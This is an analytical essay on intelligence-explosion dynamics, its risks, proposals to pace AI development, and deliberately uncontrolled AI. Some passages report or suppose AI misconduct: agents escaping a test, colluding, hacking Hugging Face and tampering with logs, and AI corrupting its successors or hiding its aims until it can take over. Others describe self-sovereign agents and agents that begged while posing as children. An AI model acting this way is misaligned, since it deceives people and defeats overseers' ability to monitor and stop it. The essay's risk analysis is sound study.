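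How serious this would be depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of an economic model and got opposite results. In the first, companies could largely make up for scarce computing power with more researchers. In the second, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, additional researchers would achieve very little without additional chips. Chan and colleagues conclude that, under the second assumption, the limited data suggest software alone would not cause an explosion.

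Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reply that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed stock of chips should allow more and more experiments as software improves. This holds if small experiments remain informative. But if each experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the latest model, better algorithms would not allow more experiments, because companies would use them to train a larger effective model and the experiments would have to grow to match.

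Researchers already extrapolate from very small models to much larger ones, and cleverer researchers might do it better. But some discoveries are useful only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, yields much larger gains with a great deal of computing power than with little. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version of this pattern, in which an algorithm helps only if the company has enough computing power to exploit it. In that case, AI could keep discovering better methods, but the company's models would stop improving until more chips arrived.

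An explosion driven only by software could begin in existing data centres on the electricity they already use. If progress needs a growing supply of chips, it also needs power stations, capital and permission to build. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. But more capable AI also brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. This wider economic loop could sustain acceleration even if software alone could not, but it would run more slowly because it involves factories and construction.

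Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. Models can partly avoid this problem by attempting tasks and learning from whether they succeed. This works well in AI research, where an agent can change a training program and measure the effect, but less well in biology, where a result may take months of laboratory work.

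This suggests that an explosion might stay narrow, at least for a while. An AI system that keeps getting better at improving algorithms does not necessarily get better at running a hospital or judging a legal dispute. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow abilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. They also describe how narrow acceleration could lead to broad acceleration, for instance if a narrow system discovered a way for models to learn from very few examples.

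Finally, training a leading model can take three months or more, and adding researchers does not directly shorten that. Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of starting again. More efficient training can also let a company reach the same ability sooner. Nobody knows how much time either method can save.

### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

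Two papers from 2026 try to test the whole feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a better model must raise research effort for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so doubling effort goes with doubling efficiency. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch index, as does doubling computing power. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, so each point must raise it by at least about 15%.

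The best rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period and use Anthropic's survey figure of a fourfold gain for the end. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to average 15%.

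By this estimate, AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration. The true value may be lower than 9%, because the fourfold figure is probably too high and faster engineering increases total research effort by less than it increases engineering. However, 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful, and the most recent points on the index may well be worth more than the early ones. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that the company saw a substantial return from them.

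*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) expresses Yudkowsky's chain-reaction condition as a formula. Progress amplifies itself if the reproduction number, a term from the study of epidemics, is above 1. Burtsev defines this number as χ·a/σ, where a is how much a gain in AI ability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and the rest of the development process, and σ is how quickly research gets harder.

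For example, suppose a is 1.5 times σ but only 60% of the benefit survives. The reproduction number is then 0.9, and each gain fades. If the company improves its review process so that 80% survives, the number rises to 1.2 and gains start to build on each other, although the AI model is no more intelligent than before. This is why Burtsev thinks no particular level of intelligence marks the start of an explosion.

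His model also limits how fast gains can grow. If the reproduction number is 1.2 and improvements take six months to lead to better research, a small gain can grow by at most 20% every six months, however many researchers and chips the company adds. To go faster, the company has to shorten the cycle or strengthen the feedback. Since research keeps getting harder, a reproduction number above 1 can fall back below 1. A company may therefore go through a period of self-amplifying progress that ends well short of superintelligence.

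Burtsev's calculation for several companies is less reassuring. Suppose that an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 further improvements there and, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs, 0.4 at the other. Neither laboratory could keep the process going alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, which puts the industry above the threshold. Separate audits of each company would miss this.

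Fast progress is therefore poor evidence of whether the number is above 1. Progress can be rapid with a number below 1 if companies spend enough on people and chips, and with a number slightly above 1 it can at first look no faster than in an ordinary good year. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know how much each model contributes to its successor. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data even on how much AI companies spend on running AI for their own research.

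The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, nevertheless expects an explosion soon. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. The term means, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world if it could have only one of them. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

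This was a sharp change. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for a lesser milestone, AI that a company would choose to keep over its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts only slightly. At that time, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

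Lifland and colleagues changed their minds largely because of METR's estimate for Anthropic. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which they translate into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. By their reckoning, this is five months ahead of the scenario they published in 2025. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and the lower end would make a much weaker case for 2027. The forecast also depends on more than how soon AI can replace researchers. Even if a company replaced all of them, r could still be below 1, or a shortage of chips could hold back its millions of AI researchers.

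## Why an intelligence explosion would be dangerous

Fast progress is not harmful in itself. Most people would be delighted if AI did ten years of cancer research in one. So even someone who accepts the whole case for an intelligence explosion needs further premises to conclude that it would be dangerous.

The most important assumption, which Ord supplies, is that an intelligence explosion would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. AI capabilities would advance faster than safety research, companies' own deliberations and society's ability to respond. If everything sped up equally, people would face the same problems sooner but be just as prepared for them. People usually repair the faults of a new technology after they appear, but the argument also assumes that some mistakes would be too large or too lasting to repair. Finally, it assumes that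 developers would carry on despite warnings, most likely for fear that a competitor would.

In their September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues describe three dangers: society could fail to adapt in time, people could lose control of AI systems, and checks on power could weaken.

### Too little time to adapt

AI can speed up design much more than it can speed up factories, clinics or parliaments. A threat that needs little besides design can therefore arrive before a defence that also depends on slower work. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines, both of which AI could help to design. A virus copies itself and spreads unaided, but people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to one person at a time. Suppose it takes a year to design either one and another year to deliver the vaccine. If AI makes design ten times as fast, an attacker could design about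 ten viruses in the time it takes to deliver one vaccine.

Political decisions are hard to speed up too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) imagines the events of the past century happening in ten years. In this scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a far riskier course of action.

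This danger would remain even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. It should be smaller in computer security, where defenders can use the same AI as attackers, but even there, part of the defence is slow. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and fixing them is now the bottleneck.

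### Losing control of the systems

A company could lose control gradually, through a series of sensible decisions. It gives more research to AI because AI is faster, and its staff review the results. Eventually the AI produces work faster than people can read it. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck at that point, so the company must either slow down or let AI do the reviewing too. If AI does the reviewing, the staff see less of the work and over time lose the expertise to judge it. A misaligned system would then have a good chance of escaping its closed environment, or tampering with the training of its successors, without anyone noticing.

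An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 shows part of this danger. The company had given about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues report that the agents instead coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions.

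The incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The incident supports only part of this forecast. It shows that agents can break out of a test and interfere with the evidence, but not that they could survive for long once people were trying to remove them.

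Speed makes these problems worse because flaws can pass from one model to the next. AI already helps write the code and training data for new models and evaluate how well they work. At Anthropic, a Claude model reviews every proposed change to the company's code. The company found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site, which makes it useful as an additional check but not sufficient on its own.

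Suppose testers need three months to find a subtle flaw in an AI model. If a company builds a new model every six months, they find the flaw before a successor exists, but if it builds one every two weeks, about six generations may have inherited the flaw by then. The AI systems used to look for the flaw may have inherited it too. The company could return to an older model, but only if it knew which one was sound and was willing to give up its lead. Ord adds that a single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

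An intelligence explosion would give evaluators less time to test each model, and they would need harder tests. The evaluation group METR already has few tasks long enough to test the best models. If each release is a bigger jump than the last, people get fewer chances to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. They have relied heavily on such lessons so far.

### Weaker checks on power

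Courts, rival companies and foreign armies can restrain a powerful group only if it cannot vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre them. An intelligence explosion could give a group that ability by magnifying a small lead. If one developer is six months ahead of another and progress becomes ten times as fast, its lead becomes equivalent to five years of progress at today's pace.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a state that turns a modest lead in cyber operations into a decisive one. A rival that expected this might attack first, or threaten to. Similar problems could arise within a country. Someone who wants to seize power now needs many officials, soldiers and police officers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. As AI does more of their work, fewer people have to agree.

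An intelligence explosion could let whoever leads in AI overpower its rivals, even if the AI isn't misaligned. An AI system that obeyed its owner perfectly would be ideal for this. However, leads can shrink as rivals copy methods and hire each other's staff, and AI might help defenders more than attackers. Whether this preserves a balance of power depends on whether rivals can catch up before the leader uses its advantage.

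### Whether anyone can call it safe

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that people do not understand the process well enough to call it safe. In October, Conitzer, a computer scientist, joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting it would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing security holes to ensuring that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

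Conitzer thinks the suggestions varied so much because people had different outcomes in mind. Some imagined a much stronger version of today's AI that hacks and proves theorems but acts mainly through computers. Others imagined AI that runs factories and robots but still reasons in ways people can understand. AI might also think in concepts that people cannot grasp, so asking for their approval would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. Better computer security would help with the first outcome but do little about AI that nobody can understand.

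A popular proposal is to have AI do alignment research, the work of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend. Conitzer objects that if AI takes over all of this work, building that AI will be the last alignment research people do, and they will have to get it right without knowing what the AI will face. He calls relying on this a "Hail Mary" approach, though better than nothing.

The objection is strong against a process that people start once and then leave alone. It is weaker if they test each generation before it builds the next, because they then keep contributing. Conitzer replies that the process may be too fast or too complex for people to stay involved, even if the AI tries to help them. If speed is the obstacle, that is a reason to slow the process down. Complexity is harder to deal with, because extra time helps only if people can understand what they are examining. His argument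 also doesn't establish how large the risk is, and he doubts that anyone has worked out which of the three outcomes is likely.

Conitzer also asks why developers would start something they consider dangerous. In his model, two developers each decide whether to start. Starting is worth 1 to the developer that does it, and causes expected damage r to both. If both start, the damage might add up to 2r. Alternatively, it might stay at r, because such processes either always end in disaster or never do. His payoffs lead to these results:

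| Expected damage r | If the damage adds up | If two runs are no worse than one |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both start and both gain | Both start and both gain |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Both start and both lose | Both start and both gain |
| Above 1 | Neither starts | Each starts only if it expects the other to |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma when each does better by starting, whatever the other does, but both lose if both start. Neither can then rely on the other's promise to hold back unless there are penalties for breaking it. In the bottom right-hand case, Conitzer compares them to neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. Penalties may be unnecessary in this case, because each would hold back if it could check that the other was doing so.

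The model leaves out two important complications. It gives both developers the same r, but a real company that puts the risk at 0.3 will go ahead however worried its rival is. It also counts only damage to the developers, although most people at risk work for neither.

### The case for speed

If a slowdown in AI development delayed new treatments, many people would die who could otherwise have been saved. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Chan and colleagues accept that an intelligence explosion could bring cures forward by years or decades.

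It could also speed up safety research. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters a great deal if each generation has to oversee a more capable successor. The researchers took the performance gap between a model that learned from a weak supervisor and one that learned from correct answers, and measured how much of it the agents could close. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The experiment is therefore much weaker evidence about safety problems that have no reliable score, such as deciding whether a system is being deceptive.

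An explosion could also stay under its makers' direction. Anthropic describes a future in which AI does most of the development while people still choose the research directions and judge the results. That would greatly reduce the danger of losing control, but it would leave the makers with enormous power. MacAskill and Moorhouse list a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as one of the main challenges of an explosion. They expect well-behaved AI to solve many other problems, but not those that arise before such AI exists.

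In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and that the right choices can make it very small. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. If he is right, the most doubtful premise in the argument for danger is that nobody will slow down.

### Reporting and inspection

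Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their software is improving, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Companies would also report incidents involving AI systems that they use only internally. Existing rules either cover internal research poorly or fail to specify what to measure. Such reports would help outsiders see an intelligence explosion beginning, but would not slow it. They would also have to be frequent, because if progress became ten times as fast, a quarterly report would cover as much change as now takes two and a half years.

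Reports also depend on the company's honesty, which is one reason to station inspectors inside it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already does this at power plants. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators who have roughly the same access as an employee, and Amodei wants a law that requires every leading developer to do the same. Inspectors can check whether a company keeps its promises and may notice problems that it would prefer not to publish. They cannot find flaws that no existing test detects, or stop a dangerous project unless the law gives someone that power. Amodei's outline would let the government block public releases and internal training.

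### Pacing

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted the option of a slowdown because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

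Reliable ways to check compliance would solve the problem of the neighbours with the candles, but a prisoner's dilemma also needs enforcement. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed enforcement powers to slow every company except its favourite. Stan reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the Hugging Face incident. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa therefore went too far, at least about individual companies, when he told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown.

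Amodei makes a more specific proposal, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company develops a significantly more capable model, during which it could not use that model to improve future ones. This would directly address inherited flaws by giving people time to examine each generation before it shaped the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Its commitment covers only research meant to improve capabilities, so the new model could presumably do safety research in the meantime. That would help correct the imbalance Ord describes, although the two kinds of research often overlap.

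The wait would not delay AI progress much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model from Lifland's group and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because research would continue with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

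Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Lifland estimates that the postponement delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he raised the slower speed in his comparison from 50 to 85 kilometres an hour.

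The time needed depends on how hard alignment is. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but his waiting period would provide far less. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Because America's lead over China is much shorter, he wants an immediate pause followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

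## What counts as a deliberately uncontrolled AI

Proposals to slow AI development assume that developers want to keep control of what they build. Some people might not care whether they keep control, and a few might want to lose it.

An AI counts as deliberately uncontrolled if its maker or operator chose to give it a harmful aim, leave out its safeguards, or give up the means of stopping it.

An AI can have a harmful aim, lack safeguards, or be impossible for its maker to stop without having the other two features. A military drone that hunts enemy soldiers has a harmful aim, but if an officer must approve each strike and can call the drone back, it also has safeguards and can be stopped. A novelist might run an unfiltered language model on a laptop because the filtered ones refuse to write a convincing murderer. The model lacks safeguards, but it has no harmful aim, and closing the laptop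 stops it. Someone might also set up an agent to sell weather forecasts, run it on strangers' computers, and destroy the only password. The agent has a harmless aim and still refuses harmful requests, but its maker can no longer switch it off.

The drone fits the category awkwardly, since an army may control it very well. People also disagree about whether its purpose is harmful. Yampolskiy (2015) observes in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* that an AI that enforced Islamic State's version of religious law might seem malevolent in the West, and one that enforced liberal democracy might seem malevolent to Islamic State. He considers it an important research problem to distinguish a malevolent AI from a slightly more effective weapon. It is easier to establish whether a system lacks safeguards or an off switch, because that depends on how someone built it or set it up.

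The word "deliberately" excludes accidents. OpenAI did not intend its agents to escape from a test and break into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes computing professor Vishal Misra, who called the security of the test environments "extremely lax". Lax security is a deliberate omission only if the people in charge knew about the gap and chose to leave it. Outsiders may struggle to tell, because careless and malicious companies can build much the same system.

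The three choices are most dangerous together. While a person can still stop a harmful system, they may change their mind, or the police may step in. Once nobody can stop it, the system can keep pursuing its harmful aim even after the anger behind it has passed.

### Yampolskiy's pathways to dangerous AI

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, sorted the ways in which an AI could become dangerous by cause and by timing. Three of his causes lie outside the system: someone's purpose, someone's mistake, and the environment. The fourth is the system's own development, as when it modifies itself. Each can make the system dangerous before deployment, meaning before people put it to use, or afterwards. His examples include these:

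| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A programmer builds software for crime, or sabotages a safe design | A hacker reverses the goal of a medical AI, so that it tries to cause cancer |
| By mistake | Developers give the AI goals that conflict with human values | The AI misunderstands a command |
| Environment | People obtain a complete AI from an unknown source, such as an alien radio signal | A cosmic ray flips a crucial bit in the computer's memory |
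| Independently | The AI develops goals of its own while improving itself | The AI behaves well for years while waiting for a chance to take over |

Yampolskiy calls the cosmic ray statistically very improbable, and he thinks the usual film plot, in which a machine becomes self-aware and rebels, is probably the least likely path. He also admits that the two stages are hard to separate, because a fault can enter at both and the moment of deployment means little for an AI that keeps rewriting itself.

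*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from published research, used this classification as the starting point for its own because it was simple, comprehensive and widely cited. The repository gives the example of a person who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain, which it classifies as purposeful harm after deployment.

That example is ordinary misuse, since the propagandist stays in control. A hacker who corrupts an AI system and permanently sets it loose would fall in the same cell of Yampolskiy's table. The table classifies dangers by how they began, not by whether anyone can still stop them, so it does not distinguish misuse from deliberate release.

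### Whether deliberate design is the worst case

Yampolskiy concludes that an AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against, mainly because a malicious designer can build in every fault that might otherwise arise by accident. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), a follow-up to the taxonomy, adds that the harm would probably be direct.

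He also argues that a designer may want an AI to be dangerous. Critics of AI safety research say that the supposed dangers are side effects of particular designs and may never appear, but this objection does not apply to dangers created on purpose. He thinks little could be done against malicious designers once AI is widespread. An early, benevolent superintelligence might stop them, but he considers this plan very likely to fail. He also expects prevention to have little success until governments make it a crime to create a malevolent AI.

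The argument about faults proves only that the worst deliberately built AI could be at least as bad as the worst accidental one. In practice, a malicious designer would not want most of the faults, because bugs and misunderstood commands would hinder mass murder just as they hinder curing cancer. The designer also has to make the AI pursue the intended aim, which is the same alignment problem that well-meaning developers face. That problem may be easier when the aim is destructive, because the designer need not worry about side effects.

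The ranking also leaves out how capable the system is. The strongest AI comes from a few rich companies that want a product that works. A mistake at one of them would affect a more powerful system than most malicious people could build, though malicious people might steal such a system or adapt an open-weight model that is only slightly weaker.

Yampolskiy's reply to the critics is right that if a person gives the AI a harmful aim, nobody needs to prove that one would arise by itself. But the argument then depends on someone with enough skill wanting to do this, and the AI must still be able to carry out the aim.

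A malicious designer, unlike a random bug, can study the available protections and work around them. Governments can deter, watch and arrest a person, but these measures work badly against someone who wants to die, and an arrest may come too late once the system is running by itself. An accidentally misaligned AI that hid its aims could be just as hard to defend against as a deliberately malicious one, as Yampolskiy's example of the patient, well-behaved AI suggests.

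Deliberate design is plausibly the worst case among systems of equal ability. It may not be the most likely route to disaster or the one that will cause the most harm overall, and Yampolskiy gives no figures for either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no malicious designer, which shows that serious trouble can start without anyone wanting it. But one incident is weak evidence about which route leads to the worst outcomes.

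### Who might build one

*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists eleven kinds of people and organisations that might try to create a malevolent AI. Armies, governments, corporations, criminals, hackers and would-be world rulers would do it for power, money or information. Doomsday cults might want to end the world, suicidal people might want an AI to kill them, and psychopaths might want to be remembered in history. People who deny that AI is risky might abandon all caution to prove their point, and unethical safety researchers might build a dangerous system to justify their funding.

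Most of these people would have good reason to keep an off switch. A dictator who wants to dominate a country gains nothing from an AI that no longer takes orders. Anyone on the list might choose a harmful aim, but those who might also want to give up control are mainly the cults, the suicidal and some of the psychopaths. Pistono and Yampolskiy stress the importance of knowing how large all these groups are but give no estimate.

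They think a lack of expert oversight would help such groups. A board that reviewed research proposals could stop or at least slow a dangerous project, so the groups would try to prevent governments from creating one. They could spread doubt about the danger, as others have done about climate change, or persuade a single small country to stay out of a treaty.

Secrecy would help too. Outsiders cannot inspect a company's closed source code, and patent law, trade secrets and "national security" can protect the project from scrutiny. Pistono and Yampolskiy acknowledge that open code is also risky, because people who could never have written an AI might convert a safe one into a malevolent one. They do not know how to solve this, although they note that more people have historically tried to repair software than to abuse it.

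That argument for openness applies less well to today's open-weight models, because nobody can spot flaws by reading billions of weights the way a programmer can by reading source code.

Weak institutions are the third condition. Pistono and Yampolskiy expect governments to respond to mass unemployment at different times and in different ways, which would leave a malevolent AI without organised opposition. Spy agencies that secretly weaken commercial software also create vulnerabilities that others can exploit.

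Much of what they describe is the reverse of normal safety advice, such as releasing a system without testing it. They compare their work to that of security researchers who publish weaknesses so that others can fix them, and they withheld any design details that were not already obvious. Since a careless developer can skip the same tests as a malicious one, requiring testing and review would help against both.

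### Rogue AI and unleashed agents

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), Bengio calls an AI potentially rogue if it acts autonomously and could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity. This definition includes systems that become dangerous by accident, but excludes the weather-forecasting agent with no password, which could never do that much damage.

He starts from the premise that brains are biological machines, so people could in principle build a machine with human-level intelligence. A computer that learned as well as a person would overtake people, because it could copy itself, combine what all the copies learned, and read the whole internet fairly quickly. Whoever knew how to build such a system could also build one whose goals did not include human well-being.

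Bengio thinks the fastest route to a rogue AI would be for someone with the skills and means to build one deliberately and give it the goal of destroying humanity. Hatred, cult beliefs and psychosis already lead people to violence, but he thinks the damage stays limited because such cases are fairly rare and individuals lack the means to do more. A public recipe for rogue AI would give them the means, whereas a nuclear bomb requires enormous capital and expertise, and a single bomb destroys only a city or region.

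He also describes several ways people could create a rogue AI unintentionally. An AI told to fix climate change might design a virus that kills much of the population, because the instructions were unclear about harm and people are the main obstacle. Another might learn to give itself the reward signal that its makers use to train it, and then do anything to keep it coming. Competition between companies or armies could also favour ever more autonomous systems, since these may perform better.

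The claim about the fastest route holds only if the method for building such a system is already public and affordable. Until then, only a few leading developers could build one, and their staff are more likely to create a rogue AI by accident than on purpose. Bengio's argument is more persuasive for the period after that. He writes that even if researchers learned how to build safe superintelligence, it is unclear how they would prevent other people from building a rogue one. A reliable way to make an AI pursue its maker's aims would also work for someone with terrible aims.

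*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists "unleashing AI agents" under malicious use, but several of the motives it describes are not malicious. Some people believe that AI should replace humanity. The AI scientist Richard Sutton has argued that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist it. Other people may become attached to chatbot companions and demand freedom for them. Hendrycks and colleagues think a more sophisticated version of ChaosGPT, a 2023 agent told to destroy humanity, could cause mass destruction even if nobody told it to do harm.

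This widens the range of people who might release an AI. Bengio's genocidal builder makes all three choices, whereas someone who wants to liberate AI might choose only to give up control. However, someone could believe that AI will inherit the Earth and still be far from deciding to release a dangerous system. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that sociopaths and psychopaths make up around 3% of the population. That figure is weak evidence of how many people would release a destructive AI, because the great majority of sociopaths and psychopaths never attempt a massacre.

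### Borderline systems

Suppose a criminal sells access to a chatbot that writes fraudulent emails. The seller chose this harmful purpose and left out safeguards against it, so the chatbot is a deliberately uncontrolled AI. What the customers do with it is also misuse, because each customer decides whom to cheat and the seller can still shut down the server. Both terms can apply to the same chatbot because "deliberately uncontrolled" describes how someone set up the system, while "misuse" describes how people use it.

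Researchers sometimes make a model misbehave on purpose, for example by training it to pursue the wrong aim and then checking whether their tests detect this. The experiment with the agent and the coin was a harmless version. Williams (2025), in *If AI attempts to take over world*, reports that Anthropic researchers regard making models misbehave as part of making them safer. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* compares someone who studies malevolent AI to a doctor who studies how diseases arise and spread.

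If its aim is harmful, the research model meets the definition, however good the researchers' reasons. Its safeguards lie outside the model, in the closed environment, the monitoring and the researchers' ability to delete it. Keeping a model contained in this way is very different from deliberately releasing it, but only as long as the containment works. Yampolskiy imagines hackers or campaigners for machine rights helping an unsafe AI to escape from a laboratory, in which case the person who lets it out chooses to give up control.

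An open-weight model may come from someone who means well. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a research team excited to publish an AI with biological research abilities, which could speed up medicine but also help someone develop a weapon. If ten teams could publish such a model and nine think it too dangerous, the tenth can still decide the outcome for everyone by publishing it.

If the team publishes the model without safeguards, the model counts as deliberately uncontrolled even if the team means well, because the team knowingly left the safeguards out and cannot recall the copies. Each user can still switch off their own copy. The case is harder if the team includes safeguards but knows that users can train them away. If that knowledge were enough, almost every open-weight model would count as deliberately uncontrolled, and the term would be of little use. It makes more sense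 to apply the term to the version a user creates by removing the safeguards, and to hold that user responsible for removing them, although the team may still have been reckless.

### Agents without an off switch

Some developers are trying to build agents that pay their own way. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four levels of independence:

- An ordinary agent depends on a person who pays for its computing power and can easily shut it down.
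- A self-funding agent earns at least as much as it costs to run, but whoever owns the computer can still turn it off.
- A self-copying agent survives if new copies appear faster than people can remove the old ones.
- A fully self-sovereign agent also changes its own methods when circumstances change, so that it can continue without anyone's direction.

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues judged that no system had reached the last level. They cited tests in which agents given whole freelance jobs finished only 2.5% of them. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, so their limited ability is probably less of an obstacle now.

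The Automaton, an open-source agent from Conway Research, is a documented attempt to build a deliberately uncontrolled AI. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* explains that the agent wakes at regular intervals to check its tasks and its balance of digital money. It economises when money runs low and stops when the balance reaches zero. Its maker, known as Sigil, describes it as a self-replicating agent with "no human operator required". Conway Research also rents out servers and AI models to such agents without asking for an account or proof of identity.

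Sigil's updates mention buying more servers for this service. An Automaton that runs on them may need no operator, but the company that owns the servers could presumably still shut it down. Such an Automaton would count as self-funding in Qu and colleagues' scheme.

Agents on Spore.fun, which launched in 2024, have their own digital wallets and social-media accounts, issue cryptocurrencies to pay their costs, and create successor agents. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) explains that a protected part of the computer can seal an agent's secret keys, so that even the person who launched the agent cannot read them or act in its name. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) concludes that no human can "reach in and stop" such agents. This is a little too strong, because the owner of a computer can still switch it off. But to stop an agent for good, people might have to persuade the owners of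 many computers to do so at once.

These agents are also fragile because, as Qu and colleagues note, most rely on a single source of income, typically joke cryptocurrencies, which a change in a platform's rules can wipe out. Some may be less independent than their makers suggest. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* reports on a survey of more than 1,900 projects in which most cryptocurrency platforms for AI agents showed no clear evidence that their agents traded autonomously.

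An agent that must earn money to keep running can do harm without a harmful aim. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes agents that begged strangers for $20, said they would be shut down without it, and sometimes pretended to be children. Qu and colleagues worry that similar agents could drift into crime if it paid better than honest work. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) warns that this access creates new ways for agents to do harm. Safety training reduces this risk, but Qu and colleagues doubt that it would always withstand a steady financial incentive.

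People usually build such agents for profit. An agent that can move between hosts is less likely to lose its income if one of them closes its account. But a maker who wants the profits may share a wallet with the agent, and can then hinder it by withdrawing the money. Qu and colleagues expect such arrangements to come before fully independent agents. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to the Automaton because agents like it "lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI". The software developer Nader Dabit defended it as an experiment. Bankless partly agreed with both and recommended testing such agents in controlled settings, where people could still switch them off.

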